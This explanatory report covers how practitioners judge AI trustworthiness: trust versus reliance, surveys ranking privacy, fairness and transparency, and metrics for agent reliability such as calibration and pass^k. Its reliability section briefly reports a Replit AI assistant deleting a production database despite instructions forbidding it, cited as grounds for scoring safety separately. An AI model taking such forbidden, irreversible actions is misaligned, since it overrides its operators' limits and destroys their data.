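# Trustworthiness criteria for AI systems as practitioners use them

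## What does it mean to call an AI system trustworthy?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy when the system and the organisation behind it have properties that would justify trusting it. People use the word when discussing credit-scoring models, software that reads X-rays, chatbots and programs that carry out tasks on their own. Those who build, buy and run these systems need a working definition because they have to decide which ones to put into use. They commonly consider whether the system works reliably, whether they can find out enough about it, whether it treats people fairly and, for some models, whether anyone can explain its outputs. Governments, standards bodies and expert groups also publish formal frameworks that list requirements.

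The review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that in both philosophy and psychology, trust is an attitude one party holds towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party. Trust in an AI system is the attitude that it will serve the user's goal when the user is uncertain and has something at stake. Reliance means acting on the system's output, with or without trusting it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles and found that many treat trust and trustworthiness as the same thing. This confusion matters because a developer who has made users more trusting, say with a friendlier interface, may conclude that the system itself has improved.

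### A treatment recommender in intensive care

A hospital tool that recommends treatments shows how trust, trustworthiness and reliance differ. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) built an interface for one such tool, the AI Clinician, and had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while using it on real patient cases. The model recommends treatments for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its developers divided past patients' records into four-hour steps and used vital signs and laboratory values to sort the steps into 750 patient states. They then defined 25 possible treatments by combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five doses of vasopressors, drugs that keep blood pressure up. An algorithm estimated which treatment would do most to prevent death in each state. When the paper was written, nobody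 had tested the model prospectively in a clinic, and critics had objected that its advice often departs from what bedside doctors think right.

If the recommended doses would save lives, an experienced doctor who disregards them distrusts a trustworthy tool. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), the product of a panel of 18 experts, calls this "unwarranted distrust". In earlier experiments that Sivaraman and colleagues cite, experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whatever its quality. If instead the old records misled the algorithm and the doses do harm, a junior doctor who finds the screen convincing trusts a tool that does not deserve it. Researchers describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

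In experiments, people readily rely on AI advice they don't trust much. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with AI advice that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. They rated wrong advice about three quarters of a point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, yet accepted the wrong advice half the time (374 of 748 occasions). They also rejected 16% of the correct advice. Trust and acceptance were still loosely related, since participants accepted correct advice far more often than wrong advice. Because the cases were invented and most participants were nurses, the percentages are weak evidence of what happens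 on any actual ward. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes a similar result with physicians only, in which an incorrect AI classification of patients steered most participants' treatment decisions, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

A doctor may also think highly of the tool but not act on it because the patient has refused the treatment. In the sepsis study, explanations generally raised clinicians' confidence in the AI but did not appear to change how often they agreed with its recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the tool throughout, some drew on it in every decision, and some accepted or overrode each recommendation whole. Many "negotiated" by following only part of a recommendation, such as the advice on fluids, while delaying the vasopressor.

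### Practitioners, end users and decision subjects

Whether the sepsis tool deserves trust depends partly on who is asking, because people have different relationships to it and different evidence to judge it by.

A practitioner is anyone whose job is to design, build, test, deploy or manage AI systems, in industry or applied research. For the sepsis tool, the practitioners are the data scientists who trained the model, the engineers who connected it to the hospital's records, and the managers who bought it and monitor it. They can retrain the model, restrict it to certain wards or switch it off. They can also examine the training data and compare error rates across thousands of patients, but they usually do not see the individual patient.

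The doctor is the end user, a person who works directly with the system's outputs. She sees the patient, the recommendation and any explanation shown on screen, and she can follow the advice, change it or ignore it. She normally cannot inspect the data or correct the model.

The patient is the decision subject, a person affected by a decision made with the system. Someone with severe sepsis may be unconscious and may never learn that the tool existed. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, point out that decision subjects cannot stop using a system, because they were never using it, and may have great difficulty contesting its results. Researchers expect them to care more about why a model led to a particular decision than about how it works.

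Knowles and colleagues use a slightly different grouping of users, subjects and "controllers", who develop, purchase, monitor or regulate AI and judge it by formalised criteria. They warn that these criteria may not match the ones users and subjects apply. A statistical definition of fairness, for example, may leave out what a patient would consider unfair. One person can also have more than one role. An intensive-care doctor who sits on the hospital's purchasing committee is both an end user and a practitioner, and may well ask for different evidence in each role.

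### The properties people look for

Reliability means performing as required, consistently, under the conditions of actual use. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a similar definition from an international standard, under which a reliable item works without failure for a stated period in stated conditions. The conditions matter most in practice. For example, a sepsis model that performs well on one hospital's records may do badly at another that measures blood pressure less often. Validation, a related term, means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

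Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its tests and the way it was built. Interpretability is a narrower property, the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself turns inputs into outputs. A short list of rules for fluid doses is highly interpretable, while a neural network with millions of weights is barely interpretable. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output or behaves as it does. An explanation produced by a separate method after training is called post-hoc, and its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. A hospital could therefore publish every test of its sepsis model without the model being interpretable. It could also show a doctor a clear, persuasive explanation that is wrong about how the model works.

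Fairness means that a system does not unjustifiably disadvantage individuals or groups. A fairness metric expresses part of this idea as a formula that compares outcomes or errors between groups. For example, a metric could compare how often the sepsis tool recommends too little fluid for women and for men.

Practitioners and researchers do not consistently distinguish between transparency, interpretability and explanation. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia, 7 of whom said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. Ten of the 15 tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. But *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) ties interpretability to the end user's understanding of a system's underlying principles,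 so it depends on the person as well as the model. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), some researchers treat the terms as synonyms, some draw major distinctions, and some consider the search for definitions futile. A practitioner who tells an interviewer that a model must be "interpretable" may therefore want a simpler model, a chart of the inputs that mattered, or better documentation, and the answer is hard to use unless the interviewer asks which.

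### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" rests on a mistake. They usually start with Annette Baier's test for telling trust from mere reliance, which is whether a failure would leave us feeling betrayed or just disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an alarm clock. If the clock fails to ring, its owner is disappointed, but if a friend who promised to wake him forgets, he may feel betrayed.

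Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but he hardly trusts her to. A chronically ill man does trust the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. The doctor cares about the patient's interests, whereas an AI system has no motives. Trusting a doctor also places a duty on her, and she deserves blame if she neglects it. If a system's wrong diagnosis leads to a death, it makes no sense to blame the software, so people look to its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that one can have great confidence in an AI system only in the way one has confidence that the sun will rise, and prefers the term "reliable AI". Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, also reserve trust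 for the designers, developers and deployers, who can answer for failures. Duenser and Douglas worry that talk of responsible machines gives developers a way to avoid accountability.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* makes the best case that trust doesn't always require goodwill in the thing trusted. For Nguyen, one kind of trust is relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, whereas on a pavement she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. This kind of trust can still be betrayed, because a person who stops questioning a thing has made it part of her own thinking and acting, so its failure resembles a failure of her own memory or hands.

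Nguyen argues that a climber trusts the rope itself, not just its manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to it, which can't be learned from the manufacturer's intentions. The view that trust in an object is really trust in its maker is even weaker for machine learning, because developers may not understand how their own models work.

Hatherley's point about motive is weaker than his point about obligation. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill, and reports that most theorists have given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. The point about obligation survives, because professionals have duties and a dosing model has none, but it leaves open whether some conceivable machine could be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and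 Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define honesty through trust and confine it to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, which plainly excludes the sepsis tool.

Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside interpersonal trust, so much of the disagreement is about which of two real phenomena should be called "trust". Both matter in a hospital. When a doctor late in a long shift enters the dose an AI tool recommends without checking it, she trusts the tool in Nguyen's sense, and whether that is safe depends on the tool's reliability. If the dose is wrong, the patient's family needs a person or an institution that can answer for it. That is a good reason to consider the organisation as well as the software when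 judging trustworthiness.

### What the research on practitioners consists of

Most of what researchers know about practitioners' standards comes from asking practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection, with a review of 161 empirical studies. It uses "responsible AI" to cover work on fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy, safety and related aims.

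The nine reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases by keyword. They also searched databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, where they read only the first 300 results of each query, and followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that concerned AI rather than software in general and gathered evidence from people in industry through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods. They excluded studies solely of public-sector developers, academic researchers or end users. They read all the papers themselves, without generative AI. All nine have published studies of the kind they were collecting, and five work at Microsoft Research. Because the starting set came from their own knowledge, it may favour their own research communities, though the later searches should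 have corrected some of that bias.

Interviews are the most common method in the collection, appearing in 106 papers with 27 participants on average. Surveys appear in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers report contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and ask them about it, and two report controlled experiments. Participants come overwhelmingly from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, with few from Asia, and the studies often over-represent white men. This probably affects the findings, because Deng and colleagues found that national regulation and company policy shape which issues practitioners notice. European interviewees, for instance, often trace their awareness of privacy to EU data-protection law.

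The search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern predictive models. Deng and colleagues say generative AI is substantially under-studied and doubt that findings about documentation or accountability apply directly to it. The collection is therefore a much better guide to how people judge a credit-scoring model than to how they judge a language model that writes code or acts on a user's behalf.

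Interviews can bring out criteria that no questionnaire writer thought to list, show what people mean by a word like "interpretable", and reveal how a team settles a disagreement about releasing a model. Repeated interviews can also trace change. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast went back in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

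Interview studies are a poor way to measure how common a view is. If 7 of 15 people say that two words mean the same thing, the share in the whole profession could be from about 25% to 70%, and that calculation assumes a random sample. Interview studies seldom have one, because they recruit through contacts and volunteers, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Interviews also can't establish that a particular explanation or test report caused anyone to approve a system.

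People describe their values more readily than their habits. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who recognise a value in principle do not always prioritise it in daily work, and that more than 120 of the 161 papers mention companies putting other AI development ahead of responsible AI. An engineer may sincerely tell an interviewer that fairness is essential, then release a model without a fairness test because the deadline left no time for one. A researcher would need to see the release records or observe the engineer at work to find that out.

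## Which criteria do practitioners put first?

No single criterion comes first in every survey. Practitioners name privacy most often when asked which ethical principles they know about or which ethical problems they see in their employer's software. When asked which values matter most, they put transparency first in one survey and stand out for choosing fairness in another. Reliability is hard to place because most of the researchers did not offer it as a separate answer.

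Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 industry studies and found four surveys that compare how practitioners prioritise different values. They report that privacy ranked first in all four, while fairness and transparency were near the top in two and below criteria such as reliability, safety and accountability in the other two. The surveys only partly support this summary. Privacy clearly comes first in two of them, and the researchers in those two did not ask what matters most.

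### What practitioners say matters most

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared survey responses from three groups in the United States: a sample of the public matched to the census, crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data, and practitioners, meaning people whose work involves AI. After removing respondents who failed attention checks, they had 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. They recruited most of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at a large technology company.

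Jakesch and colleagues asked members of the public, crowdworkers and practitioners to choose the five most important values from a list of 12: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, dignity, inclusiveness, solidarity, sustainability and social good. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers made similar choices, though fewer of them picked accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, choosing fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. Jakesch and colleagues do not report that practitioners put privacy first.

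Respondents then rated how important seven of the values were in particular settings: a bank that automatically rejects loan applicants, a clinic that adjusts treatment plans, a company that places adverts and a streaming service that recommends films. Practitioners rated most values lower than the public did. After adjusting for the setting and respondents' backgrounds, Jakesch and colleagues found the largest gaps for accountability, transparency and privacy, smaller ones for safety and fairness, and none for autonomy. Even the gap for accountability was only about a tenth of the scale.

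Practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did when asked to pick five values from 12, yet they rated its importance slightly lower. Picking five meant leaving out seven, so the choices reflect how much people cared about fairness relative to the other values. The ratings required no such trade-off and reflect how much people cared about fairness in itself. Practitioners in this sample gave fairness higher priority among the values than the public did, but there is no sign that they cared about it more.

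In the last task, respondents chose between conflicting values. One question was whether developers should protect privacy if collecting less sensitive data would make the predictions less accurate. Most respondents put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness, and all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. These answers are the survey's best evidence that practitioners value privacy highly, although the other groups did too. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. The choice depended heavily on the setting, with respondents favouring performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the adverts.

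Part of the difference between practitioners and the public comes from who works in AI. In the practitioner sample, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and liberal respondents chose fairness more often. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. Women and black respondents rated most values higher than other respondents did, and the practitioner sample had fewer of both, which explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict lower ratings, so technical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. If the usual volunteer bias applies, the profession as a whole would rate these values lower still.

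Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, asked 99 people in 20 countries, including AI practitioners and people working in law, to rate the significance of 21 principles. Respondents could endorse all 21. Transparency got the most support (77.8%), followed by accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%).

These percentages combine the two professions. Khan and colleagues also compare 52 practitioners with 29 "lawmakers", their term for the legal group, although the two groups total only 81 of the 99 respondents. All 52 practitioners endorsed transparency, and 45 endorsed sustainability. Accountability, safety, human dignity and beneficence were each endorsed by 44, privacy by 43 and fairness by 39. Explainability had the fewest endorsements, with 38.

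Only seven people separate second place from last, so the order below transparency could easily change with another sample. Khan and colleagues give tied principles the same rank, which puts fairness "seventh" among practitioners even though 17 of the 21 principles had more support. Fairness had slightly more support from practitioners (75%) than from lawmakers (72%), who ranked it fifth. Its lower rank among practitioners therefore doesn't reflect lower support, and doesn't need the explanation Khan and colleagues suggest, that practitioners may have trouble interpreting fairness technically.

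Transparency came first and explainability last, which is also odd. Khan and colleagues describe transparency as including understandable explanations of a model's decisions, which is close to what most researchers mean by explainability. Respondents may have understood transparency as openness in general, or favoured the more familiar word.

### What practitioners know about and what they see going wrong

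Privacy comes first when practitioners are asked which principles they are aware of. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, asked 100 practitioners this about the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. "Privacy protection and security" received 18% of the answers. "Reliability and safety" and "human-centred values" each received about 15%, followed by accountability (13%), and fairness and transparency (12% each).

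Those figures are shares of answers, so they understate how many practitioners were aware of each principle. They fit a total of 355 answers, which would mean that 64 of the 100 practitioners ticked privacy, 53 reliability and safety, 43 fairness and 42 transparency. Another 12 ticked a box for all the principles. About 20 more people had therefore heard of privacy than of fairness, but someone can know a principle well from compulsory company training and still think another matters more. The respondents were also fairly new to developing AI, since 71 had two years' experience or less.

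Privacy again came first in a survey about ethical issues in software, not just AI. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, of whom 14% were data scientists. They asked which ethical issues were present in the software that respondents' employers develop, and invited respondents to describe them. About half did so, and the researchers coded the descriptions into 164 entries. Privacy accounted for 42 entries, accessibility for 19, accountability for 18, transparency for 14 and environmental issues for 10.

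Olson and colleagues do not consider these descriptions generalisable. The counts also measure how often people noticed a problem, which can be less often at companies that care more about it. A firm that takes privacy seriously may have fixed its privacy problems, so its staff would report none. The transparency entries had little to do with understanding a model. Half of them concerned companies that misrepresented their products, and only one respondent complained specifically that users were not told how algorithms worked.

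### Where reliability stands

These surveys cover reliability under other answers. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a safe system "performs reliably and safely" and that a high-performing one "consistently produces good predictions", so a respondent who cared mainly about reliability could have chosen either value or both. Practitioners chose both values less often than the public did. This might mean that they worry less about reliability, but the survey did not measure reliability separately from protection against harm or from speed and accuracy.

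The list that Khan and colleagues used also omits reliability. The nearest principles are predictability and effectiveness, with 43 practitioners each, and accuracy, with 40. Pant and colleagues used the word but combined it with safety. A respondent in Olson and colleagues' study described poorly tested updates that led to severe bugs. Most engineers would call that a reliability failure, but the researchers classified the problem under accountability.

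Olson and colleagues also asked what the employer considers most when developing new features, which is closer to asking about working priorities. Of 180 respondents, 103 chose "ensuring high-quality standards", with performance, safety and accessibility as examples. Another 30 chose user satisfaction, 25 investors' expectations and 22 release deadlines. Reliability would belong with quality standards, so the result suggests that reliability ranks high in software work generally. The result probably overstates employers' concern for quality, since few people like to say that their company puts its investors before the quality of its product.

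All four surveys are also limited by being about ethics. An engineer may regard reliability as ordinary engineering rather than an ethical value. She could tick fairness on a questionnaire about responsible AI and still refuse to release any model that fails under normal use. Low scores for reliability in such a survey would therefore be weak evidence that practitioners care little about it.

### Why the rankings differ

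The four groups of researchers asked different people different questions, as the table shows.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Main result | Nearest answer to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 140 US practitioners, plus the public and crowdworkers | Which five of 12 values are most important? | Practitioners chose fairness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often | Safety; performance |
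| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries | How significant is each of 21 principles? | Transparency, then accountability and privacy | Predictability; effectiveness; accuracy |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 AI practitioners, mostly early in their careers | Which principles are you aware of? | Privacy and security, then reliability and safety level with human-centred values | Reliability and safety, as one answer |
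| Olson and colleagues | 217 software practitioners | Which ethical issues are present in your employer's software? | Privacy, then accessibility and accountability | None among the most common answers |

Practitioners may put different criteria first depending on the question, even if their views stay the same. Suppose an engineer in Berlin maintains a model that scores loan applicants. If a researcher asks which principles she knows, she may name privacy first, because EU data-protection law governs the records she works with. If asked what is wrong with her company's software, she may describe an app that blind customers cannot use. If asked to choose the most important value for a lending model, she may say fairness.

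Regulation helps explain why privacy ranks so high. In the studies from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy was practitioners' main concern because of European and Californian privacy laws. These practitioners were usually thinking of software in general rather than AI. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, workplace rules and policies were the most common source of awareness, with 23% of the answers, ahead of the news media with 20%. A law that requires staff to handle data in a certain way makes privacy part of their daily work, whatever they would put first given a free choice.

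*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethical principles varied by role and region. Jakesch and colleagues found that respondents who knew user research, the study of how people use a product, rated most values higher than other respondents did. They suggest that these respondents may have learned to empathise with users.

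The effect of a practitioner's country is harder to separate from other factors. Deng and colleagues cite a comparison by Di (2023) in which American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers hoped it would reduce income gaps between regions. They also cite a survey by Pant and colleagues as showing that the Australian government's principles shaped Australian practitioners' awareness. The survey cannot show this, because the principles were its answer options and only 9% of the respondents lived in Oceania. In Olson and colleagues' sample, the two largest groups were white men from richer Western countries and black women from the Global South, mostly Africa. The women reported more influence over ethical issues at work, but such a sample cannot show how much of the difference comes from nationality, gender or race.

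*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of practitioners who build AI agents, argues that the survey format Jakesch and colleagues used reveals little about why people prefer one value to another. The other surveys share this weakness, and a larger sample would not fix it. Two engineers might both choose privacy, one because she fears a fine and the other because she thinks people have a right to it. They would probably disagree about a project that was legal but intrusive.

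Like most research on practitioners, the rankings offer little guidance on language models and agents. Khan and colleagues finished collecting answers in April 2022, and Pant and colleagues finished in February 2023, when chatbots based on language models had only just come into wide use. The four settings that Jakesch and colleagues described all involve predictive models. The survey by Olson and colleagues is more recent, but it covers software in general.

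### Problems found and not fixed

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, asked 34 practitioners what they had dealt with and what they had done about it. Of these, 23 filled in a questionnaire and 11 took part in interviews based on the same questions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, looking for people who knew at least the basics of trustworthy AI or had worked on it.

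Twenty of the 34 participants had encountered privacy in their projects, 18 transparency, 17 security and 13 fairness. Baldassarre and colleagues offered only these four principles, so their study cannot show where reliability would rank. Some participants still raised concerns related to reliability when explaining why they cared about trustworthy AI, mentioning the need to solve "mission-critical tasks" and to provide models that people could use in the real world.

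The order again follows the law fairly closely. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that privacy leads because regulations require it, and that fairness comes last because no clear, shared rules exist for it. They add that practitioners may not always recognise a fairness problem. The participants' reasons for caring fit the legal explanation. Of the 34 participants, 27 agreed that they wanted to avoid violating legal requirements, 26 that they wanted to improve overall quality, and only 19 that they wanted to keep users or avoid losing business.

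Half of the participants, 17 of 34, said they had found a trustworthiness problem and not fixed it. In 12 cases the team fixed the problem itself, and in five a third party handled it. Only 12 people gave reasons for leaving a problem alone. Seven said a fix would have taken too much time, and six said it would probably have reduced the system's performance, for example its accuracy. Five mentioned human effort, five the lack of a tool to automate the work, and four the financial cost. Nobody said the team had no idea how to solve the problem.

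The researchers recruited a small sample through contacts, and the answers do not show how serious the problems were, so the result does not establish that half of all AI teams release systems with known faults. Also, 19 of the 34 participants said that only 1% to 30% of the projects they developed went into production, and a team may reasonably leave a problem in a prototype it is about to abandon. The reasons are more informative than the percentage because they show that people who knew about a problem and had some idea how to solve it still put other things first.

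Practitioners in larger surveys reported the same pressures. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, they often named time and cost as obstacles to ethical development. One said that some principles need "additional work which isn't required for the software to be operational". Olson and colleagues found that 14 of 22 people whose employers put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations. Among those whose employers put investors first, 14 of 25 said the same.

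Practitioners also often lack the authority to act on their own priorities. Of the 121 respondents who reported ethical issues and answered the question, 30 told Olson and colleagues that they could rarely or never intervene. Of 116 respondents, 31 said that raising the matter with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the final product.

Practitioners' answers about hypothetical systems are a poor guide to what they will do when the accuracy of their own models is at stake. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, practitioners leaned towards fairness when it conflicted with performance, but the scenarios, set in a bank and a clinic, were hypothetical, and the practitioners had nothing to lose from a less accurate model. In the study by Baldassarre and colleagues, half of the people who explained why they had left a real problem unfixed said that the solution would probably have made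 the system perform worse. The two studies had different participants, and the problems in the second did not all concern fairness.

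## How do practitioners judge whether a system is reliable?

Practitioners judge reliability by measuring it and by having people check the outputs. They can measure how often a system is right on representative cases, how well it performs when inputs change, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, whether repeated runs give the same result, and whether it continues to perform well after release. Teams that run AI agents, which use a language model and tools such as databases to carry out tasks in several steps, mostly depend on human checking and strict limits on what the agent may do.

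### Accuracy on representative cases

Accuracy is the share of test cases a system gets right. It is informative only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. A loan model that scores 95% on salaried applicants may do badly on self-employed ones.

A test's answer key also has to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models partly on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Dropping those tasks raised the models' accuracy significantly.

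Accuracy counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as equal failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They score safety separately, by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, since the final result may look correct even if an earlier step was harmful.

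### Robustness to changed inputs

A robust system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. One simple measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 80% of ordinary requests and 60% of reworded ones scores 0.75. The ratio needs to be reported with the accuracy itself, because an agent that succeeds on only 20% of requests in both conditions also scores 1.

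Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of data such as dates, and reworded each instruction in five ways. Most models handled the failed tools and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" would fail many real customers, because they phrase requests differently from test writers.

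### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. To measure this, testers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a diagnostic model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right. The gap is 20 percentage points, and a doctor who skips a second check because of the stated confidence will be wrong 30% of the time instead of the 10% she expects.

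A model's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the cases that need checking. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

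### Consistency across repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Even with that randomness turned off, rounding differences and the load on shared servers can change the output.

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. In customer service, every customer needs the agent to succeed, so pass^k is a better fit. To estimate pass^k for a task, testers run it several times and calculate what fraction of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes,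 so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 50%.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how often they pass every attempt when given eight attempts at each task. Suppose that three agents each succeed on 90% of their attempts and that the attempts are independent. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it passes all eight attempts on 0.9⁸, or 43%, of tasks. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. It passes all eight attempts on every task in the easy half and on 0.8⁸, or 17%, of those in the hard half, which makes 58% overall. The third always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so it passes all eight attempts on 90% of tasks.

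| Success rate on each task | Average success | Eight out of eight | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half, 80% on half | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on one tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

An average success rate doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. If one task's success rate rises from 90% to 100% and another's falls from 90% to 80%, the average stays the same. But if attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding eight times in a row rises by 57 percentage points on the first task and falls by only 26 on the second.

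The last column shows outcome consistency, a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent succeeds. Still, the agent in the bottom row is the easiest to deploy, because a team can find the tasks it fails and give them to people. The agent in the top row might fail any task, so someone has to check them all.

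The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. If a database is down all morning, the failures cluster. Clustering makes eight successes in a row more likely for a given average success rate, but it also means that every customer that morning has the same problem.

Tests of real agents show similar gaps. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, but it succeeded eight times out of eight on only 25% of the tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) tested each model 20 times on 507 business tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was only 18%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58%, and second on 20 out of 20, with 47%. It must have succeeded almost every time on about half the tasks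 and failed most of the time on the rest. A buyer who compared only single-attempt scores would have ranked four models above it, although at least three of them were less likely to succeed 20 times in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, which dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the period, although accuracy rose a good deal. The study used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting the models to tools for each, so other setups might give different results.

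### Stability after deployment

A system is stable if its performance stays within agreed limits after release as the data, the model and the surrounding software change. As a basic check, practitioners compare accuracy on recent cases with accuracy at release and investigate any drop larger than a set threshold.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams whose instructions and tests had become closely fitted to one model's behaviour. Switching to a newer model could break the agent, even if the new model scored higher on public tests, so one team kept the old model running alongside the new one.

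Teams often cannot measure a system's recent accuracy because they don't learn the right answers until later. An AI insurance agent's mistakes, for example, may show up only as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

### How teams check agents in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents. They focused on 86 survey respondents whose agents were in production or on trial with users. All the questions were optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

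Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true figure for human review could be between about 57% and 86%. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known answers, and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another. Some teams that built test sets spent months collecting and labelling data. Coding agents are easier to check, because compiling a program and running its tests gives a clear pass or fail.

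All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and the team sent low-scoring responses to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. This saves work only if the scores separate good responses from bad ones. If both get the same scores, most of the bad responses will reach users.

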